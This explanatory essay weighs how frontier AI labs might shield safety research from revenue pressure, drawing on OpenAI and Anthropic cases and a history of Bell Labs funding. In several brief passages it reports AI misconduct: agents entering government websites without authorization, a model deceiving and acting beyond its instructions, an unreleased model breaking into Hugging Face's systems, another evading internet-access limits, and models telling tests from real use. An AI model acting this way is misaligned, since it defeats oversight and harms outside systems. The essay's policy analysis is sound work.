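# Separating Frontier AI Research from Revenue Pressure

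## What would research be separated from, and which decisions matter for safety?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That money comes from customers and investors, who expect something in return, often by a particular date. So a decision that seems technical, such as whether to test a model for another month, also affects sales. Revenue pressure is the influence of sales, launch dates, rivals' releases and investors' expectations on a decision.

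One possible remedy is structural separation, a lasting division of money, authority, staff or information between research and the business that sells its results. A chief executive's promise to put safety first doesn't qualify, and neither does a staff norm, because people can drop either one without changing a budget, a contract or a law.

### From training run to release

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next fragment of text in a collection that covers nearly the whole internet. Post-training then changes the model's behavior, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Post-training once took about 1 percent of the computing power; by 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team of more than 30 people, improvements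 in capability increasingly come from this later stage. Because a company can train a finished model further, training isn't really a single event, and there are few points at which anyone has to decide whether to stop, though someone could do so at many.

The next stage is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves before anyone uses or releases it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes the process. OpenAI defines tiers of risk in advance for areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. It then runs a set of tests whose scores are an indirect measure of the real danger. If a score is above a preset level, the model may have crossed into a higher tier, and OpenAI then gathers evidence that takes longer to collect, such as by having experts try to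 make the model misbehave. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. The final finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", which a deadline could influence.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such tests are also getting harder to trust because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models more often tell a test from real use.

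A model can matter before its release because the developer's staff usually have it earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that built it, where it already does useful work. Employees often get versions without the usual refusals, and these versions sometimes have permission to change code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases: OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug Codex's own training, and Anthropic's staff widely used its Mythos model while they were still developing it.

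Release comes last, and it can be limited in several ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. OpenAI organizes its controls around the same sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

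The boundary between research and product is often unclear. Codex, for example, was a research instrument, an object of research and a product for sale all at once. Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, yet *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) still treats the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question. California's law on frontier AI does cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it leaves a key trigger word, "extensively", undefined. Two departments can have separate offices and budgets and still work on the same model, so it makes more sense to identify the decisions that need protection first and then decide how to separate research from product.

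### Five decisions

The safety-relevant research decisions are what safety work to fund, how long to test, what to publish, whether to continue a training run or use a model internally, and whether to release a model.

Funding decisions are easiest to see in how a company allocates computing power. When OpenAI tightened its safety controls in August 2026, the new monitoring added 20 percent to the computing it needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Somebody had to choose monitoring over other uses of that capacity, such as a bigger training run or serving paying users.

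How long to test is a less visible decision, because a company can shorten a test without canceling it. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4.

Under an arrangement it announced in November 2026, OpenAI has some say over what outside assessors publish and when. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. There are decent reasons for both powers. For example, a report on a security hole should probably wait until someone has fixed it. But if an assessor writes a warning before a launch and publishes it afterward, the warning is much less useful.

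Decisions to continue a training run or to use a model inside the company get less attention than they deserve because no customer is waiting on them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until it had further safeguards, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning.

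There are two reasons to treat this decision as separate from release. First, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if models acquire dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training. Second, a model used internally helps build its successor, so internal deployment is, as Kwon and Casper put it, upstream of everything the company later sells. They add that internal systems have no release schedule and tend to change continuously. A rule that takes effect at launch would miss all of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older and more ambitious safety policy, partly addresses the problem. It requires safeguards before deployment at the "High" capability level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans.

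The decision to release a model also matters for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. (Ray describes a canceled release, NPR a delayed one.) The case shows that a company under revenue pressure can hold back a model over safety concerns. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be cautious, since it announced the decision one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Holding a model back would be harder without that pressure and with a rival about to launch.

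### Four routes

Revenue pressure can affect the five decisions through four routes, and it is rarely as direct as an order to skip a test. A separation that blocks one route may leave the others open.

The most obvious thing to separate research from is commercial control of money, meaning budgets and above all computing power, which safety work and products draw from the same pool. Investors help fund that budget. Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing includes a warning that the company's own technology could put humanity at risk. The filing's section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. These disclosures are candid, but they inform buyers about risks to their investment and don't oblige the company to delay anything.

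Authority depends on who holds the power of override, which is the ability of an owner, chief executive or board to reverse a decision or dissolve the separation itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a deployment needs. A board committee oversees the result, but the executives who can approve or reject the recommendation are also responsible for the company's sales. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the features that a dozen companies' policies share. One is a commitment to halt deployment if dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections do. How effective such a commitment is depends heavily on who can waive it.

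Revenue pressure also reaches individuals through pay, shares and promotion. An engineer who owns stock gains from a successful launch. An evaluator whose next promotion depends on a product manager's opinion may learn not to raise marginal concerns, even if nobody tells them not to. Organizational structure matters for the same reason. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that corporate research teams have become tightly integrated with product teams.

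The remaining route is information, meaning knowledge of launch dates and sales forecasts. A tester who knows that the launch is on Thursday may interpret an ambiguous result more favorably than one who doesn't. Sometimes the schedule is written into safety policy. OpenAI commits to consider every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, but it will not consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. Neither provision is outrageous, and few people want a new report on a model that is about to be replaced. But the provisions make the company's launch plans and its rivals' releases formal inputs to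 safety decisions, and no amount of discretion among the testers would change that.

### The designs, and what to ask of them

Companies and governments have tried several kinds of structural separation, mostly outside AI:

- A corporate laboratory with a protected budget gets research money that a rule fixes in advance and that the product side cannot change at will; Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, is the famous example.
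- A separate legal entity is a company or charity with its own board, accounts and contracts, though another company may still own it.
- A nonprofit owner is a charity that controls the business and can, at least on paper, put its mission ahead of profit.
- A laboratory without products has nothing to launch, and so lives on what its backers give it.
- An information barrier is a set of rules that stop one part of a firm from learning from, or communicating with, another part.
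- Ring-fencing is the UK legal requirement that large banking groups hold retail banking in a financially and operationally independent company.

These designs differ too much to compare on general merit, so it helps to ask three narrower questions about each. The first is which of the four routes it cuts. An information barrier, for example, can hide the launch date from a tester without changing the tester's budget. The second is which of the five decisions it gives to people who don't answer for sales. The third is who can override it, since someone nearly always can. Even when the law imposes the separation, a legislature can repeal that law, although repeal takes longer than a board decision.

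### Freedom to explore and freedom to refuse

People who admire the great industrial laboratories usually point to researchers' freedom to choose their own questions and spend years answering them. Safety at an AI developer depends at least as much on the power to delay or refuse a step when that costs the company money. A design can provide the freedom to explore without this power. Suppose a laboratory has ten years of guaranteed funding, and its staff discover that a new model deceives its testers. They can study the deception for as long as they like, but if the parent company alone decides on release, it can ship the model the following week.

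AI companies' published research suggests that a good deal of exploration already happens under revenue pressure. Strauss and colleagues collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 2,157 from five large companies, 383, or about 18 percent, were on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for such work than any of the six universities in the comparison. The choice of topics is less reassuring, since only 4 percent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. They may be partly right, but the figure for the universities, which don't have chatbots to sell, was only 6 percent. Paper counts are evidence about exploration, but we can't tell from them whether any of the researchers could have stopped a launch.

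Conversely, a small review board could hold a veto over every release but do no research. It would then depend on other people to run the tests and report the results honestly.

Of the five decisions, funding mainly requires the freedom to explore. The decisions about how long to test, whether to continue a training run or internal use, and whether to release a model all require the freedom to refuse. Publication can require either, depending on the paper. A paper on a general method for detecting deception is exploration, and most companies would gladly publish it. A paper showing that next month's product deceives its users is close to a refusal, and a company that would accept the general paper may strongly oppose this one.

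## How does commercial pressure reach research at AI developers?

The best evidence that a commercial deadline has changed a safety-relevant research decision concerns testing time at OpenAI, especially before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Other evidence is weaker. Company accounts show how strong the incentive to hurry is, counts of papers show which subjects companies prefer to publish on, and people who resign explain what they disliked. To show that a deadline changed a decision, a report has to identify both and give some reason to think the company would otherwise have chosen differently, which very few reports do.

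### Money

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's filing for its share sale. According to the November 2, 2026 version, described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company took in $17 billion between July and September, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It spent $17.5 billion, resulting in an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also cited a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made a profit.

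The more important figure for anyone considering a delay is the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

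Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, slightly less than it has to pay on these commitments over the next 12 months. But it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it held back a new model for a month and every customer stopped paying until the release, it would lose about $5.7 billion, or 4 percent of that total. In practice most customers would keep using the older models, so it would lose far less. Anthropic can afford to delay a model by a month, and probably by several.

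Anthropic would have much more trouble if growth stopped. Its commitments add up to about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so they make sense only if revenue rises several times over. Quarterly growth has already slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Price cuts and discounts, which Nolan suggests may be a response to cheaper rivals, reduced revenue by roughly $600 million between the second and third quarters. A safety team might well get two more weeks if it asked for them, but if it asked Anthropic to skip a generation of models, it would be asking the company to risk the income it needs for payments it has already promised.

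All of this is inferred from financial accounts. The figures are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show that Anthropic shortened any test or declined to fund any safety project.

Money for safety research apparently did fall short at OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI published no yearly amounts and gave nobody outside the company the power to enforce the pledge, so the budget was less protected than it looked. Because the 20 percent applied only to computing power secured by mid-2023, the pledge would also shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more.

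In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote in a post, reported by Fortune (2024), that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing allocation had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

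If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI made a funding decision that went against its own published promise. A deadline may have caused it, since products are the obvious competing use for computing power, but nobody has traced the refused requests to a particular launch. Politics may also have played a part. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which can't have helped the team's standing once Altman returned. Whatever the reason, the company's leaders could leave the pledge unfulfilled without breaking a contract or asking anyone's permission.

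### Testing time

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major launch after it adopted a new protocol for testing whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. A company representative who worked on the tests told the newspaper that they took one week and that this was enough time, but conceded that the schedule had been tight. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

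This evidence is stronger than most of its kind because it includes a date and a decision about how long to test, and someone speaking for the company confirmed part of the story. It still doesn't show that a longer test would have found anything. The testers finished the tests they had planned, and the people who complained didn't identify a danger that the testers had missed. The launch party still suggests there was pressure on the testers, because once a company has sent out invitations, stopping a launch over a problem also means canceling the party.

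The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had days to test OpenAI's new models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, while some had less than a week for o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

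The company's explanation is partly plausible. A program can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less scrutiny than a big advance would. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the work. Automation helps testers ask known questions faster, but it helps less with discoveries that depend on people having time to try odd things and follow up on what they notice, and a week leaves little time for that. So the 2025 report shows a real reduction in testing time, probably because of competition, though automation would have shortened the tests somewhat even at a company with no rivals.

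Public evidence from 2026 is less specific about how much time testers get, and some of it suggests that developers can slow down despite commercial pressure. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026), an opinion column from August, discussed the company's decision to slow its frontier work over safety concerns. About a month later, OpenAI held back Astra. Neither case shows how long testers get before a more routine release that outsiders aren't watching.

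### Publication

The main evidence on publication is Strauss and colleagues' comparison of companies and universities. They took most of their 9,439 generative AI papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers. With help from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords to identify papers on high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance. For much of the analysis, they credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

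Safety's share of the corporate papers may be slightly lower than 18 percent. The study's totals for the companies and the universities (6,104 papers for the universities) add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers, 795 of them from the universities, are added to them. In that case, safety made up about 15 percent of the companies' papers and about 12 percent of the universities'. Either way, a larger share of the companies' papers was on safety.

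The companies also lead in citations across generative AI research as a whole. After the adjustment for authorship, they had 1,527 generative AI papers with 119,845 citations, or roughly 78 per paper, while the universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, or roughly 22 per paper. If commercial considerations affect which papers companies release, they could have a large effect on the wider field.

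Strauss and colleagues think that commercial considerations do have this effect. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing before release, while universities came to do almost all the research on bias. Companies might well have made this shift because they feared embarrassing papers about their own products, or because they had become seriously worried about losing control of their models. Many people who fear catastrophic accidents would welcome a shift made for the second reason, even though it counts as neglect in this study. Counting papers can't distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't show who chose the topics or why.

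The study also leaves out system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models to describe their safety tests. That makes sense for a study of research papers, but it removes the publications most closely tied to a launch. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only what companies chose to publish. Google DeepMind, for example, has tightened its rules on what researchers may release. Readers cannot tell from these data whether a manager blocked a missing paper or nobody wrote it.

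### People and authority

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the fall of 2026, after three and a half years, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026). Robinson wrote that his former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

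OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's complaint is about launches, but his main examples do not involve them. One was the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. In another, a model still in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have. In the published accounts, neither accident involved a customer waiting for a product. Haste may have contributed to both, since a company in a hurry also rushes its safeguards,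 but the connection is less direct than when a company shortens testing before a launch.

Besides deadlines, Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence, and wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. If he is right, separating researchers from commercial deadlines would fix only part of the problem, because they would keep the same habits and gaps in expertise.

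爱范儿 collected online comments demanding that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The commenters suspected that people find it easier to act on principle after they have made their money. Others replied that people without money can't afford to speak out, and that being able to afford it doesn't make someone wrong. The second group has the better argument, because a former employee who still owns shares generally loses money if his criticism hurts the company, which gives him a reason to keep quiet.

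Other resignations are even less informative about particular decisions. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig warned that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Her warning explains well how revenue pressure works, but it was a prediction, and OpenAI had not broken those promises when she made it.

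In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's researchers on the safety of very advanced AI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was among those who left, but he moved to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to sell AI models to the same customers. He may have left because he disapproved of OpenAI, but his departure is poor evidence that he objected to doing research under commercial pressure.

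The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. The dismissals are more serious because they affect what the remaining staff dare to say. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

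The three published a joint letter a week later. As Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify cutting back METR's access. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.

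OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the punishment fitted the offense. A company that holds dangerous technology needs strict rules about confidential information, and exempting safety staff from them would be strange. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. The worst fear in the letter has not come true so far, since METR was among the outside groups OpenAI invited to assess its models in November.

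Neither account mentions a launch date or a sales target, so the dismissals don't show revenue pressure. They do show that the people investigating an embarrassing accident worked for the company that had caused it, which could remove them within a day. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, an evaluator who doesn't know them may be more cautious about what she tells an outside auditor.

### When is it reasonable to overrule a safety team?

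More testing nearly always has some value, so a company that never overruled its testers would rarely release anything. Testers also don't see all the costs of delay. An executive who refuses them a third week may have correctly judged that the first two covered the serious dangers, or may have given in to a deadline and found a respectable reason afterward. Outsiders have difficulty telling which happened.

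It would help to have a record, made at the time, of what the testers asked for and why somebody refused, but none is public for any of the cases above. For GPT-4o, we know about the launch date and the tight schedule, but not whether anyone formally asked for more time. The Superalignment team reportedly asked for more computing power and OpenAI's leaders refused, but the reports don't give their reasons. Most of what we know comes from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a journalist or to leave. Satisfied employees have less reason to do either, so the evidence probably exaggerates how often safety staff lose arguments. But it also misses cases where a tester quietly drops a concern because the launch is close.

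Safety-minded researchers also win some of these arguments. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how the shortage of top researchers gives them leverage over their employers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it, including a California bill on independent audits, though the company attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best people.

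So commercial pressure can favor safety when a developer depends on scarce researchers who might leave. But these victories concerned lobbying and donations, and none gave testers more time before a launch. The leverage also belongs mostly to the few scientists whom rivals would pay enormous sums to hire. Evaluators and program managers are easier to replace, yet they may be the ones who have to report that a model isn't ready.

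## What did Bell Labs' funding protect, and what did it leave to the parent company?

Bell Labs, best known for inventing the transistor, was the research and development arm of the Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. A small charge on almost every telephone bill in the country paid for its research, so a physicist's salary didn't depend on whether the latest switchboard sold well. This funding sustained long-term research for almost six decades, but it gave researchers very little say over what the parent company did with the results.

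### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, owned all or most of about two dozen local telephone companies, as well as a long-distance network and Western Electric, which made the equipment. Bell Labs began work in 1925 as a nonprofit corporation that AT&T and Western Electric owned equally, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979). Because AT&T owned Western Electric, it controlled both shares.

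Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design specific products, while a license fee funded research and early-stage development. Each local company paid this fee to AT&T under a license contract that covered research, advice and other central services, and AT&T passed part of the money to Bell Labs. In the mid-1970s, Bell Labs accounted for about 40 percent of what the fee covered. The rest went to AT&T's own departments, including marketing and legal work.

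The rate changed several times, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42529* (1949) explains. The contract dated from 1880 and specified 2 percent of a local company's gross earnings. AT&T cut the rate to 1.5 percent in 1929, but kept the right to go back to 2 percent on four months' notice. It cut the rate to 1 percent in October 1948, after the commission had challenged the fee. In October 1974 it stopped charging a percentage and began charging each company a share of AT&T's actual costs, plus a return on the capital AT&T had invested in the services. Pacific Telephone, the Bell company in California, paid $29.6 million in 1974 and $46.7 million in 1975, an increase of 57 percent.

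State regulators set telephone prices that let a local company cover its reasonable costs and earn a return, so callers paid the license fee as long as the regulator accepted it as reasonable. When the fee was set as a percentage, it also rose whenever prices did. Three price increases in California in the 1940s added about $330,000 a year to the fee, and the California Public Utilities Commission complained that the local company got no appreciable increase in services in return.

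Most Bell Labs employees did not do research in the usual sense. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by a former Bell Labs researcher, puts the staff at more than 14,000 in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981, with about 6 percent in the formal Research Area. Research, including similar work in other departments, took about 12 percent of the Labs' budget. This research spending was roughly 0.3 percent of the Bell System's revenue, or 30 cents on a $100 telephone bill.

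### Why the money was secure

Researchers at Bell Labs could study one subject for a very long time. Their radio scientists began building experimental microwave devices in the late 1930s, and in the 1970s the Labs were still measuring how rain weakens microwave signals. Researchers didn't have to write long grant proposals, and Noll recalls that they only had to convince a department head.

The guarantee applied to the laboratory as a whole, but individual departments had to bargain for money every year. A department that overspent faced a freeze. One that underspent could lose its approval to buy equipment, so managers sometimes let suppliers ship empty boxes before the year ended.

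Even for the laboratory as a whole, the budget was only partly protected. Western Electric couldn't divert research money to a late product, because that money never passed through its accounts. But AT&T could change the rate of the fee, and it decided how to split the fee between the Labs and its own departments. The local companies couldn't bargain very hard with AT&T. It owned about 90 percent of Pacific Telephone, for example, and the California Public Utilities Commission saw no basis for treating the contract between them as an arm's-length deal. In practice, though, AT&T had little reason to cut research while callers were paying for it.

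Callers kept paying for research through their telephone bills because they had no other company to switch to. If a telephone company with competitors adds a research charge to its bills, some customers will switch to one that doesn't. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, argues that AT&T's regulated monopoly let managers back projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever. General Electric and IBM also did basic research in their laboratories, and Riordan notes that they too had monopolies or near-monopolies on important products.

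A Bell Labs executive named Tanenbaum made a similar argument to the California commission in the 1970s. He said that if the local companies stopped paying, much of the research would probably not be done, since its scope went far beyond what manufacturers normally fund. He was defending his own laboratory's income, but I don't think anyone in the hearings explained convincingly who else would have paid.

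AT&T's monopoly revenue made the research affordable, but the company still had to choose to fund it. According to Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, AT&T was never formally required to run a research laboratory. Noll gives most of the credit to the people who worked there, and Riordan also mentions military funding during the Cold War.

The government won concessions from AT&T in return for tolerating its monopoly. It had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and the two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both accept. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay in the regulated communications business. It also had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents for a reasonable royalty. These terms would have ruined research at an ordinary company, because rivals could use its inventions without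 sharing the cost. AT&T could accept them because its telephone customers had already paid for the research. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits the compulsory licensing of the transistor patent with creating the semiconductor industry.

### Product work on the research budget

By the 1970s, the boundary between research and product development was weakening. Two accountants working for the California Public Utilities Commission studied the license contract for two years. They judged that $154 million of the $218 million Bell Labs spent on research and early development in the year to April 1976 was related to products.

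The accountants still missed one of the clearest cases, accepting a project called "Engineering Studies of Business Communications Systems" as a proper use of the fee. Two other parties to the hearings, Compath and the California Interconnect Association, objected, and the commission agreed with their description of the project. It cost about $7 million over two years and mainly served the Dimension, an office switchboard that Western Electric was selling against competitors. Staff set standards and planned features for the switchboard, and built models for pricing such equipment. The license fee paid for all of it, so ordinary callers subsidized a product that most of them would never use.

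The accountants' test was too broad elsewhere, treating even basic physics as product work because it might eventually lead to a product. The commission rejected that reasoning but decided that callers should pay for only half of the basic and applied research, because the results were as likely to help Western Electric sell equipment as to improve the network. Based on the Labs' rough breakdown of its work, this shifted about $6.5 million a year in costs from Pacific Telephone's callers to its shareholders. The commission had no power to stop the fee itself.

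So revenue pressure affected research even though no one cut its budget, because managers charged commercial work to that budget. An AI developer with a protected safety budget would face the same temptation, and would find it even harder to separate safety research from commercial work. For example, teaching a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably is arguably safety research, but it also improves the product customers want to buy.

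### After the fee ended

The Bell System broke up on January 1, 1984, to settle another antitrust suit. AT&T gave up 22 local companies with assets of about $115 billion, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage. It kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, but the license fee ended. The local companies set up their own laboratory, Bellcore, and agreed to support it for an initial period of roughly five to seven years. They later sold it, and the new owner's need for outside customers radically changed its research.

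Research at the former Bell companies survived the break-up. In a study for the National Science Foundation a few years afterwards, Noll concluded that funding and staffing had held up well, although he worried about the future. He later counted about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001, according to the National Research Council. Spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. American consumer prices nearly doubled in that time, so if those figures are not adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly changed.

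The pressure first affected how soon research had to pay off. Riordan writes that research became increasingly difficult to justify if it might not add to profits within several years. Headcounts can't confirm this, because a scientist on a two-year project counts the same as one on a 20-year project. The National Research Council came to a similar view, though, and blamed competition, lower prices and the expectation that AT&T would lose market share.

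Lucent is a good test of whether a percentage rule can protect research without a monopoly. AT&T split off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996, along with most of Bell Labs. Lucent went on funding the Labs at roughly 1 percent of revenue, about three times the share of Bell System revenue that had gone to research in the 1960s. But it earned that revenue by selling equipment in a competitive market, and when the company shrank, so did the research budget. Pierce, a former research manager at the Labs, had written to Noll in 1986 that manufacturing was a much less stable source of income than an essential service.

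The break-up can't be the whole explanation, because companies that had never collected a license fee were also giving up science. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, examines large American companies between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over that period. The value that scientific research appeared to add to a company also fell, while the value of its patents held steady. The paper links the change to globalization and to companies narrowing their range of businesses, and finds little sign that science had become less useful for invention. In a later paper with Jungkyu Suh, the three researchers report that research fell from about 30 percent of American business spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015.

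Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer later found that part of the reason is who uses the results. Companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it, and less when their rivals' inventions do. Safety research doesn't fit this pattern neatly. If a rival copies a method for detecting deceptive models, its developer probably loses few sales. But most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the work, so the company has little commercial reason to keep funding it when money is short.

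### Hickman's answering machine

In early 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine about six feet tall in his office that beeped and recorded a caller's message on magnetic tape if nobody answered his telephone. AT&T then ordered the Labs to stop research on magnetic storage, Wu writes. Hickman's work stayed hidden until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's laboratory notebook in the company archive and published the story in 1993.

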